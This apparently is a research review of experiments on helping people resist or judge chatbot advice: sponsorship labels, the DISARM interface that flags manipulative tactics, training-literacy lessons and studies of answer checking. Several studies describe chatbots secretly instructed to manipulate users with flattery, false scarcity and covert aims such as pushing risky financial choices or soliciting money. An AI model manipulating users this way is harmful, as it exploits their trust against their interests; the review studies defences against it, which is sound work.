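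After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between the five groups. People who had followed a sales pitch therefore seemed to value their choice about as much as everyone else. Salvi and colleagues then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again.

The share who kept their book hardly changed in the search group (down 1.2 points) but fell by 3.2 points in the placement group and by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups. In the undisclosed persuasion group, 26 people gave up their book for the dollar and 5 did the reverse. The fall was just as large among those who had already seen the warning and labels, so they seem to have learned something from the full explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels. Most people who had kept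 their book the first time did so again. Since the alternative was a dollar, not another book, we can't tell how many would have chosen a different book from the catalog.

The stakes were also low. In the second choice, about two-thirds of participants preferred $1 to a book from a catalog with an average price of $7.40, so they had little reason to examine the labels carefully.

The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so these were on average as good as the others, and choosing one wasn't necessarily a mistake. People in all five groups were about equally confident that their book suited them. The experiment is strong evidence of influence, but it can't show over-reliance or whether labels help people reject bad sponsored products while accepting good ones.

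### Flagging manipulation during the conversation

Smith and colleagues tested a much more detailed disclosure. They asked 488 Americans to seek advice from a chatbot on an everyday topic, such as managing money. The chatbot ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful aim. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about savings towards high-risk decisions.

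Before each reply, the chatbot privately planned which of 17 tactics to use, if any, and which of 5 hidden incentives the tactic would serve. The tactics included flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority. The chatbot backed off when the user resisted. All participants talked to this chatbot, 250 in an ordinary chat window and 238 through an interface called DISARM, which used the private plan to show users what the chatbot was doing.

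After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM began with a notice in the middle of the screen, which warned that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure in the latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social). A short tutorial followed. From then on, a small tag appeared under every reply that used a manipulative tactic. Users could click on the reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, a sentence on how it might be affecting them, and the aim it might serve. They could also open a summary of the conversation, which listed the tactics and aims so far and described what a healthier assistant would have done.

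The researchers had tested an earlier version on 12 people. These users rarely opened a detailed panel beside the chat and found the amount of information overwhelming, but they did read tags and explanations attached to the messages. The first chatbot was also so openly manipulative that users hardly needed the explanations. The researchers removed the panel and made the chatbot subtler.

In the main experiment, participants rated how true they thought a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation in which the chatbot tried to raise their agreement with it. Agreement rose by an average of 15.3 points in the ordinary window and 3.3 points with DISARM, 78% less. After adjusting for topic, Smith and colleagues estimated the difference at 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3).

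DISARM also lowered people's trust in the chatbot's good intentions, which averaged 3.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.0 in the ordinary window. With DISARM, people rated the chatbot's advice as more biased and were less inclined to act on it. DISARM substantially reduced both trust and the chatbot's influence, whereas the banners about sycophancy had slightly lowered trust without clearly reducing influence.

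### How users replied

Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages that the DISARM users wrote, and a message could fall into more than one category. They also examined whether users who wrote more messages of a given kind changed their beliefs more or less.

| What the message did | Share of messages | Users who did this more often |
|---|---|---|
| Continued without resisting | 40.5% | Moved further towards the chatbot's aim |
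| Argued with the content of the advice | 28.4% | Moved less |
| Tried to change how the chatbot answered | 24.0% | Moved less, though the evidence is weaker |
| Expressed doubt, unease or anger | 7.0% | Moved less |
| Challenged the chatbot's motives | 4.6% | Showed no clear difference in direction |

Users challenged the advice about six times as often as the motives behind it. Many pointed out that the advice didn't suit their circumstances, and some asked for alternatives or told the chatbot to stop pushing paid apps. Users asked for sources or proof in only about 1% of messages.

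This suggests that people don't have to confront a chatbot about its aim to benefit from knowing it. Many may have read a flag, privately decided to ignore the advice and continued politely, which fits Friestad and Wright's account. But the researchers didn't classify the messages of people without DISARM, so we don't know whether the flags made users argue more. The DISARM users also wrote some of their messages before the first notice appeared. And people who are hard to persuade may argue more, whether or not arguing protects them.

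### Resistance without a test of discrimination

Like Orchinik and Rand's experiments on political persuasion, the DISARM experiment gave every participant a chatbot with an agenda, so the 78% reduction shows that users resisted the chatbot but not that they got better at telling good advice from bad. With an honest chatbot for comparison, Smith and colleagues could have checked whether DISARM users still accepted good advice, including good advice that was flagged by mistake.

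Users' suspicion may have spread beyond this chatbot. At the end of the study, the researchers told all participants about the chatbot's hidden aim and asked about AI assistants in general. Trust had fallen in both groups, but the belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind had fallen further among DISARM users. They might have learned a sensible lesson about companies' incentives, or judged all assistants by one that researchers had built to mislead them.

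A real product would often flag replies by mistake, because it would have no access to another chatbot's private plan and would have to detect manipulation from the text alone. When two of the researchers labeled 100 replies by reading them, they agreed only moderately, and a language model given the same task barely agreed with either of them. The product might therefore flag a lot of honest advice and miss some manipulative advice.

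Smith and colleagues also chose topics and aims that had produced large changes in belief in an earlier study, which left more influence for DISARM to remove. They tested the notice, tags, explanations and summary together, so the opening notice might have produced most of the effect. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Someone who repeatedly reads that a chatbot is manipulative might not want to admit that it changed her mind.

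### Differences between the disclosures

| Setting | When people saw the disclosure | What it revealed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin jars | With each suggestion | The adviser's financial incentive | Advisers exaggerated more |
| Mental health chatbot | Before the conversation | A general motive, which the researchers had invented | Opinions of the chatbot changed |
| Writing assistant | Before writing | The AI's answers to a values survey | Writers used less AI text in one of three versions |
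| Sponsored books | At the start and beside each sponsored book | Which books the chatbot would promote | No significant drop in sponsored choices |
| Harmful advice (DISARM) | From the third reply, on each manipulative message | The tactic, the exact words, how they work and the aim | 78% less change in belief |

Timing alone doesn't explain why DISARM worked, because the "Sponsored" labels also appeared during the conversation, next to the books they described, and the coin-jar note was directly below the advice. But DISARM's flags were more specific than the labels, marking the sentence the chatbot used to promote a product rather than the product itself. If Salvi and colleagues' chatbots sold books mainly by criticizing the alternatives, flagging those remarks might have helped even though labeling the sponsored book didn't.

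DISARM also explained how each tactic might affect the reader. The readers who had seen labels but changed their minds after the full explanation are some evidence that such explanations matter. But people may not need so much detail. Orchinik and Rand's short general warning about motives cut attitude change by about half, even without flags on individual messages.

The stakes may matter as much as the wording. Someone who learns that an adviser is pushing risky investments has a better reason to resist than someone who learns that a novel is sponsored. The readers in Salvi and colleagues' study could ignore the labels and still get a book they liked.

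People who stop relying on a chatbot also need something else to rely on. Participants in the DISARM experiment already had a view of the statement, so they could resist by keeping it, as could most participants in Orchinik and Rand's experiment. Salvi and colleagues asked readers to pick a book from a large catalog without looking the books up online, so much of what readers knew about the alternatives came from the chatbot that was selling to them. The coin-jar guessers had only a brief look at each jar. Cain points out that people's guesses become more scattered when they discount advice and fall back on their own poor information. Revealing an aim may therefore help least when people know little about a subject, which is often when they ask for advice.

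Finally, DISARM correctly presented the chatbot as deliberately manipulative. Cain and Banker argue that disclosing human advisers' conflicts of interest works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. In one such experiment, advisers knew the true value within a narrow range, and listeners later received feedback that often exposed advice outside that range. Learning that a doctor lies to patients is very different from learning that the doctor might be biased without realizing it. Much of the sycophancy in ordinary chatbots resembles the second case, because it comes from training and involves no plan to deceive. Flagging a sycophantic reply would reveal no hidden aim, and the user might agree with every word of the reply.

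## Experiments that explain how chatbots are trained

Researchers can teach people how a chatbot's training works instead of labeling what the chatbot is doing. Someone who knows that a chatbot predicts words and that human raters helped shape its answers might work out where it is likely to go wrong.

Researchers have tested lessons lasting from a few minutes to two hours, and one trial studied physicians who had received 20 hours of training. Some studies measured what people knew afterwards, others what they intended to do, and others how they acted on a chatbot's answers. To show that a lesson helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, a study has to include both and compare how often people accept each.

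### Lessons from before ChatGPT

In a 2021 experiment, before ChatGPT existed, Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin had people read a short text warning that machine-learning models perform worse on data unlike their training data. Reading it significantly reduced over-reliance, according to *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025). This warning is more useful than a general one because users can sometimes tell when a case is unusual. Chiang and Yin then studied broader lessons for non-experts in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions* (2022).

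Puppart and Aru also cite a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel, in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, as a good lesson should. But these earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT.

Surveys and other comparisons in which participants aren't given a lesson are harder to interpret. In a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians who were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose the treatment an AI system recommended than those who were extremely familiar with it. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and following a system less often is an improvement only if its advice is bad.

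### Four minutes on word prediction

Puppart and Aru tested a lesson about ChatGPT on 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. All of them read a short introduction to what ChatGPT does well, and 19 also read about how it predicts the next word, how to write good prompts and what kinds of mistakes it makes. The longer text included real examples, such as one in which ChatGPT described an Estonian statesman as an Olympic wrestler. The other 17 pupils read only the introduction. On average, pupils spent 4.3 minutes on the full lesson and 0.9 minutes on the introduction alone.

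The lesson didn't cover human ratings or how OpenAI makes money. It warned that asking "Is the following text well-written" may nudge ChatGPT towards answering yes, but didn't mention that training can reward agreement.

Pupils then worked on eight math puzzles, each shown with a screenshot of ChatGPT's reasoning and answer. The answer was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. Pupils decided whether to use it or choose another.

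| What pupils read | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction only | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 points |
| Full lesson | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 points |

Pupils who read the full lesson rejected 36.8% of right answers, compared with 19.1% in the other group, a statistically significant difference. They also accepted fewer wrong answers, but that difference was not significant. Across both kinds of decision, pupils acted appropriately 57% of the time after the lesson and 63% of the time without it.

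These figures are all imprecise because the study had so few pupils. The reported averages and spreads give a 95% confidence interval for the lesson's effect on wrong answers that runs from a reduction of about 27 points to an increase of about 13. The paper's title, which says the lesson "does not reduce" over-reliance, is therefore too strong. The loss of discrimination could also easily be due to chance. The researchers excluded five pupils who had spent less than 30 seconds on the full lesson. Nobody in the other group could be excluded for that reason, so the two groups may have differed slightly in conscientiousness.

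It seems plausible that the lesson simply put pupils off ChatGPT. Puppart and Aru doubt this, since a general aversion should also have made pupils accept fewer wrong answers. But acceptance of wrong answers did fall, by 7 points, and the study is too small to distinguish that from the 18-point drop for right answers. Pupils had read that ChatGPT may explain quantum physics correctly and then fail at the simplest logic problem. This is accurate, but it gives a reader reason to doubt every answer and no way to tell which ones are wrong.

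The lesson also recommended asking ChatGPT the same question several times, which pupils couldn't do with a screenshot. They could still check its reasoning, which in one puzzle led to a weight of −200 grams for an object. Pupils who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones.

Across both groups, pupils rejected wrong answers 69 times but found the right answer in only 22 of those cases. A lesson about ChatGPT doesn't teach pupils to solve math puzzles, and pupils who can't solve them have little to compare its answers with.

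### Machines, tools and companions

A much larger experiment compared different ways of describing chatbots. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 604 American adults to watch one of three videos or none. Each video lasted less than five minutes:

- The machine video explained that a language model repeatedly predicts the next word, using clues from the context and choosing among the most probable words.
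- The tool video described what language models are good for and how to write clear requests.
- The companion video presented them as social beings that understand people and care about them.

Participants answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers each, such as whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. For each question, they saw a response from an invented AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's responses were right and half were wrong. Half of the responses in each group contradicted themselves, for example by answering that diving is possible and then adding that the authorities have banned it.

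Participants agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, with no significant difference between the four groups. However, the machine video affected how people dealt with contradictions. Its viewers agreed with 57% of the self-contradictory responses, compared with 62% for participants as a whole. They agreed with 87% of the consistent responses, compared with 85% for participants as a whole.

Rejecting self-contradictory answers is a useful habit, because at least one part of such an answer must be false. But in this experiment, Theta's self-contradictory responses reached the right answer just as often as its consistent ones, and rejecting them meant rejecting as many right answers as wrong ones. The result shows that the video made people more sensitive to self-contradiction, but not that it helped them recognize wrong answers.

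Participants had little chance of recognizing Theta's wrong answers by any other means. They agreed with 71% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, so their discrimination was about −9 points, although this could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues had chosen questions that few people could answer, and they suggest that some participants had mistaken beliefs that happened to match Theta's errors. Because the questions were so hard, their main analysis didn't test whether any video improved discrimination.

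The videos had clearer effects on beliefs. People who watched the companion video were more likely to credit language models with capacities such as having intentions. An earlier experiment with 470 people found the same effect. It also found that people who watched the tool video trusted the output of language models more than those who watched the companion video (4.8 compared with 4.3 on a seven-point scale). The later experiment found no matching difference in reliance in either case. A lesson can apparently change what people think a chatbot is without changing how often they accept its answers.

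None of the videos explained that developers reward some answers more than others. The companion video came closest, telling viewers that language models learn "empathy and compassion" partly from human feedback. A more skeptical viewer could have concluded from this that people gave higher ratings to answers that sounded caring.

### Playing the part of a model

One experiment did teach people about rewards. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built LLMimic, a game in which the player acts as a language model in training. They randomly assigned 274 American adults to play it for about 15 minutes or watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

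Players went through the three main stages of training. In pretraining they chose the next word in a sentence, and a wrong choice raised their error score. In the second stage they imitated example answers. One example suggested that New York had once counted as the capital of the United States, so New York was the "correct" answer to a question about the capital. This showed players how errors in training text can lead to false answers. In the last stage they saw how a reward model ranked two answers and chose the higher-ranked one.

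Two of the three exercises in that last stage were about persuasion. Players learned that training can reward persuasive answers, and that a model can tailor its arguments to the person it is talking to. This is a narrow incentive-based theory, because the outline of the game includes nothing about raters who prefer agreement or companies that want subscribers.

Each participant then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children. Another had instructions to manipulate people into giving it money. The third helped people book a hotel and promoted certain hotels as "Featured". Participants had an imaginary budget of either $100 to spend or $200 a night for a hotel.

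| Chatbot | Persuaded after the history video | Persuaded after LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Manipulator | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Hotel booking | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three | 59.4% | 48.2% |

Fan and colleagues found that LLMimic cut the odds of being persuaded by 42%, after adjusting for participants' backgrounds and the chatbot they talked to. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the reduction sounds larger than it is. The share of people persuaded fell by 11 percentage points, or about a fifth. The estimated reduction in odds is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 1% to 66%. The effect was in the same direction for all three chatbots but was not significant for any one of them.

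We can roughly test whether LLMimic helped people tell the charity from the manipulator by counting a donation to the charity as reasonable and a payment to the manipulator as a mistake. The gap between the two rates was 43.5 percentage points after the history video and 43.0 after LLMimic. The game made people slightly more resistant to both, but no better at telling them apart. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it seems to build general resistance and may weaken persuasion that does good.

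The researchers see some signs of better judgment in the amounts people paid. Participants, including those who paid nothing, gave the charity an average of $47 after the history video and $50 after LLMimic, while average payments to the manipulator fell from $20 to $11. We would hope for this pattern, but only 11 people in each group paid the manipulator anything. The instructions also told people who met the manipulator to be cautious with their money, but gave no such advice to those who met the charity.

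The hotel results are harder to score because the featured hotels were broadly comparable with the others, so choosing one wasn't clearly a mistake. LLMimic players spent longer with this chatbot (9.5 minutes versus 7.0) and rated it more persuasive, but fewer of them chose a featured hotel.

They also gave it higher scores for "truthfulness" and "social responsibility", which the researchers interpret as a sign of discernment. But neither score measured whether participants could recognize honest advice. The truthfulness score was based on whether participants said they had enough information to make a decision, and the social responsibility score on their attitude to AI persuasion in general.

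### Why the game may have worked

Trust can't explain the difference between the groups, because it fell by about the same amount in both. On a seven-point scale, it dropped from 4.9 to 4.5 after the history video and from 5.1 to 4.7 after LLMimic, perhaps because both lessons discussed AI's limitations. LLMimic players rated their own knowledge of AI more highly, but people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. The players also felt no better able than the other group to notice or prevent AI's influence on their decisions.

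LLMimic's effect may not have come from teaching players about the training stages. Players also practiced choosing persuasive messages and read about emotional appeals, so the game partly resembled the inoculation that researchers use against misinformation. Orchinik and Rand's short warning, which also covered motives and persuasion, roughly halved the effect of a persuasive chatbot without explaining rewards. A lesson on persuasion alone might have worked as well as LLMimic.

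The groups also differed in how they learned. Players made choices, watched their scores change and could question an AI tutor, while the others watched a video. Fan and colleagues recommend a more closely matched comparison in future studies. Before talking to the chatbots, both groups also answered a quiz that included a question about AI persuasion, which may have led participants to expect persuasion.

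### Practice in questioning answers

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer lesson in which pupils practised with a real chatbot. The study included 116 pupils at a French middle school, most of them aged 13 to 15. Two days before the test, 76 of the pupils attended a two-hour workshop, while the other 40 received no lesson.

The workshop began with how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Pupils then worked in small groups, where they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it on a chatbot, evaluated the result and improved the prompt if necessary. The exercises covered different subjects from the later test.

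In the test, pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The pupils didn't know that half of these prompts left out important information and so tended to produce poor answers.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
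| Average score for final answers (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Workshop pupils accepted fewer prompts of both kinds than other pupils did, but the difference was about three times as large for incomplete prompts. The gap between the two acceptance rates was therefore 23 points for workshop pupils and 13 points for the others. A test of whether workshop pupils were better at distinguishing the two kinds of prompt was not significant, so their larger gap may be due to chance.

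The evidence that the workshop helped pupils judge answers is stronger. After each response, pupils judged whether the chatbot was correct. These judgments depended significantly more on prompt quality among workshop pupils than among the others. Since incomplete prompts tended to produce poor answers, this suggests that workshop pupils had become better at telling good answers from bad ones. The evidence is indirect because the researchers used prompt quality in place of the quality of each answer and left out prompts that pupils had rejected.

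The practice may explain why this workshop did better than the Estonian lesson. Pupils in the workshop learned to compare a prompt with the task and look for missing information, which they could do without knowing the answer. The Estonian pupils had read about similar mistakes in prompts but had no chance to practice. The wrong answers they saw also contained logical errors that they had to find themselves.

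We can't be sure that the practice made the difference. School timetables determined which classes attended the workshop, so those classes may have been better at science to begin with. The other pupils had no lesson, and even two hours of unguided experimenting with a chatbot might have helped them. Clerc and colleagues also didn't cover sycophancy or checking facts against outside sources in either the workshop or the test.

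A chatbot's errors can still mislead people after longer training. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues planted errors in a chatbot's diagnostic advice, and the errors misled physicians who had received 20 hours of training in AI. Every physician in the trial had received this training, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

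### Deciding what to ask

People can also avoid bad answers by not asking certain questions. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health*, tested two brief lessons on asking ChatGPT about health, one an animation and the other a set of images. They analyzed results from 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. Participants rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT about lower-risk and higher-risk situations. The higher-risk questions would normally need a clinician's interpretation, according to the study's preprint.

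On a five-point scale, intentions to ask the higher-risk questions averaged 3.12 in the control group, 2.69 after the images and 2.42 after the animation. Intentions to ask the lower-risk questions did not differ between the groups. People who took either lesson also knew more about ChatGPT and trusted it less.

Lower trust can therefore make people wary of only some types of question. These participants became wary of one type, probably because they could recognize it. Even before ChatGPT answers, a person can tell that a question about chest pain is riskier than one about the meaning of a medical term.

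However, the study measured intentions, and participants may have given the responses they thought the researchers wanted. It also tested whether participants distinguished between questions, not whether they could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. ChatGPT can be wrong about a low-risk question, such as the one about the medical term, and right about a risky one, such as the one about chest pain. Someone who takes the risky question to a doctor is probably better off, but someone who asks nobody may miss good advice. People who ask only low-risk questions still have to decide which answers to believe.

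### Knowledge and overconfidence

Some lessons explain how a model works in much more detail. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) is a website where non-experts can look inside a model and change what it is doing. It displays the model's calculations as a grid of words, showing which word each layer would predict at each point. Users can also copy part of one calculation into another. For example, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and the same sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome". If the user drags the correct square from the first grid onto the second, the model places the Colosseum in Paris.

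In a one-hour study of 61 people with no formal background in AI, Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, an interactive diagram of a language model's parts. PatchLens users experimented more. Of the 32 PatchLens users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. One participant asked, "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday", which tests whether the model has access to anything beyond the prompt.

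Experimenting didn't clearly help users learn. On average, PatchLens users answered 7.4 of 13 questions correctly and Transformer Explainer users answered 8.7. The confidence interval for the difference includes zero, but also an advantage of nearly three questions for Transformer Explainer. The study had no pretest and no group without a lesson, so we can't tell how much either tool taught. It also didn't measure reliance.

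PatchLens users nevertheless rated their understanding about as highly as the other group did. They scored lowest, and overrated themselves most, on three topics. Two of these could matter a good deal for reliance: how a confident answer differs from a correct one, and how producing information differs from retrieving it. Someone who misunderstands the second may still believe that a chatbot looks up facts after spending an hour examining how it predicts words.

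In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes and colleagues found that among people who solved reasoning problems with ChatGPT's help, those with higher AI literacy were more confident but less accurate in judging their own performance. This correlation doesn't show that lessons about AI cause overconfidence, since confident people may also rate their knowledge of AI more highly.

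Lessons can also make people less confident that they understand language models. Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop for 13 philosophy students, and some of the most confident students became less so. "I am now more aware of how confused I am", one wrote. That may be a more accurate view of their own knowledge, but it is unclear whether it would make them check answers more carefully or just use chatbots less.

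People's own ratings are a poor way to evaluate a lesson. In the French study, neither pupils' opinions about chatbots nor their ratings of their own thinking habits reliably predicted how they used the chatbot or how well they did. In the Estonian study, pupils who had read the full lesson said they better understood how to use ChatGPT wisely, yet they rejected almost twice as many of its correct answers.

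### Results by what the lessons taught

Most of the lessons combined several kinds of content, so a study can appear in more than one row.

| Content | Lessons that included it | What changed | Evidence on discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism: how a model predicts words | Chen and colleagues and Lincroft and colleagues; with other content in the Estonian, LLMimic and French lessons | After the machine video, people accepted fewer self-contradictory answers but relied on Theta as much overall | None of an improvement from this content alone |
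| Reward: which answers training favors | Fan and colleagues, together with persuasion tactics | A charity and a manipulator both persuaded fewer people | The gap between the two stayed the same |
| Known failures and risks | Puppart and Aru; Ayre and colleagues; also part of LLMimic and the French workshop | Estonian pupils rejected more right answers; Australian adults intended to ask fewer risky health questions | Lower for answers in the Estonian study, though possibly by chance; higher for questions in the Australian one |
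| Practice in checking | Clerc and colleagues, together with mechanism and known failures | Pupils asked more follow-up questions and scored slightly higher | Judgments of answers matched the quality of the prompts more closely |

No experiment in the table compares the same lesson with and without an explanation of incentives. LLMimic is the only lesson that covered rewards, and its effect can't be separated from the effects of the persuasion tactics, the game format or the other training stages. Studies of Facebook's feed had a similar gap. Explaining the ranking's objective made users more aware of it, but nobody tested whether they could identify its errors.

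Researchers could teach all participants how a chatbot predicts words and what mistakes it makes. Half would also learn that human raters often prefer agreeable answers and that the company benefits when users come back. The other half would spend the same time learning about something unrelated to incentives, such as the computers that chatbots run on. Everyone would then answer a series of factual questions and see a chatbot's answers. Some of the chatbot's answers would be right and some wrong, and half of each kind would agree with the participant's.

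If the account of incentives improves discrimination, people who received it should reject more of the wrong answers that agree with them and still accept the right answers that agree with them. If it only makes people suspicious, they will accept fewer answers of every kind. If participants varied as much as the Estonian pupils and judged eight answers each, the study would need about 400 people to have a good chance of detecting a 10-point change in discrimination. A third group could learn about the raters but not the company, to show whether knowing about profit adds anything to knowing about training.

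## Studies of when users check a chatbot's answers

Users can learn from a lesson on how chatbots are trained that some answers will be wrong, but they still have to find out which ones, by noticing something odd in an answer or comparing it with another source. A good test of such a lesson is therefore whether people check more afterwards, and whether they check the answers that need it. Studies of what makes people check show how much a lesson would have to change their behavior.

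### People who always check and people who never do

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded what 199 people did when they could easily look an answer up. Participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. A button below the chatbot opened a Google search, and participants could also use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

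Most participants behaved the same way across all six questions. Not counting chatbots and AI summaries, 82 opened other websites for every question, 63 for none, and 54 for some but not all. Yet in written comments, 115 described themselves as checking selectively, for example when an answer sounded wrong. Some may have used other AI tools selectively, but people may also overestimate how much their checking depends on the particular answer.

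Participants were about as likely to open these websites when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. They were more likely to open them when they thought the question was too hard for a chatbot, a belief that amounts to a small folk theory about where chatbots fail. Participants who thought a question was too hard rejected more wrong answers but also more right ones, and were slightly less accurate overall. They rated the difficulty after answering, so some may have called a question hard because they had already found conflicting information.

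Searching the web didn't clearly help. Participants who visited more non-AI websites were no more accurate, perhaps because the researchers had chosen wrong answers that often appear in search results. The chatbot's wrong answer to the mirror question was Asian elephants. Bottlenose dolphins had passed the test in 2001, but a 2006 study of elephants became more famous. Several sources wrongly call it the first, so someone who searched could easily find a page that confirmed the chatbot's mistake.

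Participants who consulted more AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest checking one chatbot against another. But participants did no better on questions for which they consulted more tools than usual, so the advantage may come from the kind of person who uses several tools rather than from the extra answers.

Half of the participants saw the same answers in a warmer style, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!" After adjusting for other factors, their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice those of the other participants. The researchers emphasize this result because the effect on right answers wasn't statistically significant. But that effect was almost as large, so warmth may have made people agree more often whether the answer was right or wrong. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when they explained how they had decided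 what to trust.

### Trust and routine

In the same experiment, people who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open non-AI websites. Low trust may have led people to check, but checking may also have lowered their trust, since the researchers measured it after the task. By then, anyone who had looked up the answers might already have found several of the chatbot's mistakes.

Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, found no clear link between trust and checking (correlation 0.01) in a survey of 153 people, most of whom used chatbots every day. About two-thirds agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it, and 37% agreed that they generally trust its answers. One respondent usually trusted the chatbot after giving it all the necessary data, but still always checked the response. Pyae compares this to proofreading, which people do routinely, not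 because they distrust the writer.

A modest tendency for trusting people to check less is still possible. When Pyae excluded five people who had given the same response to all ten rating questions, the correlation between trust and checking was −0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.04. The survey measured trust and checking with one question each, and 70% of respondents were students, mostly in computing or engineering. People may also exaggerate how often they check, since most know that they should.

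Yazan and colleagues found that people who said they were familiar with AI and chatbots didn't check answers more often than others, but were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong and not clearly less accurate when it was right. The researchers suggest that knowledge helps people evaluate what they find. A lesson about chatbots should ideally have the same effect, but the study didn't test this. The researchers didn't assign anyone a lesson, and the participants who were familiar with chatbots may have differed from the others in many ways.

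### Doubt without checking

People can doubt a chatbot and still not check what it produces. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people with no training in data visualization to make and interpret charts with ChatGPT. Eight of them expressed doubts about its output, and one said it sometimes gets "pretty big things wrong". But in 60 sessions, the researchers counted only three attempts to verify the data, each by a different person. Two of these people were among the eight doubters.

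Participants mostly reacted to problems they could see, such as overlapping marks, but some serious errors were not visible. Two participants received line charts of film budgets and earnings over time that were almost identical except that they showed opposite trends, because ChatGPT had averaged each year's figures for one chart and added them up for the other. Either chart looks fine on its own, so a participant would have to ask how ChatGPT had calculated the figures to discover the difference, and few knew enough about data analysis to think of that.

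Lee and colleagues judged 42 of ChatGPT's 178 charts to be unusable or hard to use, but ChatGPT identified none of these as faulty. When participants did notice clutter, 11 of their 16 attempts to remove it failed. The researchers counted attempts to verify data mainly from what participants asked ChatGPT, so they could have missed someone who silently checked a chart against common sense.

Doubt may also fail to protect people because they don't notice how an AI system has influenced them. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied this in *First Impressions*, using AI summaries of Amazon reviews, which are written by a language model, though not by a chatbot. Each of 278 participants rated four products, such as a camera and a dog leash, three times: after reading the product description, after reading either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and after reading the other. They then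 ranked the three sources by helpfulness.

In about 28% of cases, the summary had changed a participant's rating more than the reviews had, but the participant ranked the reviews as more helpful. The opposite mistake occurred in about 5% of cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them as more helpful. They suspect that making people more skeptical wouldn't help, since these participants were already skeptical and the summaries influenced them anyway.

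The comparison is somewhat unfair to the participants because a source can be influential without being helpful. If a summary and the reviews are both negative, whichever comes first will lower the rating, and the other may change it little. A participant could reasonably consider the reviews more helpful because they confirmed the summary with details. Wang and colleagues also hadn't planned this analysis in advance. Still, the result suggests that people's own reports measure influence poorly, as they did in the experiments with warnings about flattery.

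### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Some answers contain a sign that they need checking, or a link that makes checking easier. An experiment with 308 Americans tested such features using an invented AI system, also called Theta. Participants answered difficult yes-or-no and two-choice questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw four right and four wrong answers from the system, which came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

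| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

The researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong on their own, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones.

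However, most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source, while 45 clicked on at least one for every answer that had links. As in the study by Yazan and colleagues, people checked wrong answers about as often as right ones. When Theta was wrong, participants got the question right 37% of the time if they had clicked on a source and 24% of the time if they hadn't. Some participants treated missing links as a warning sign, which was a mistake here because the researchers had added and removed the links at random.

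Contradictions were more useful signs of error. Theta wrongly answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave population figures that put the country's share at about half. Participants agreed with 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. None of Theta's right answers contained a contradiction, so anyone who noticed one had good evidence of an error. A cue can help users tell right answers from wrong ones only if it appears more often in the wrong ones, and contradictions did not in the later experiment by Chen and colleagues.

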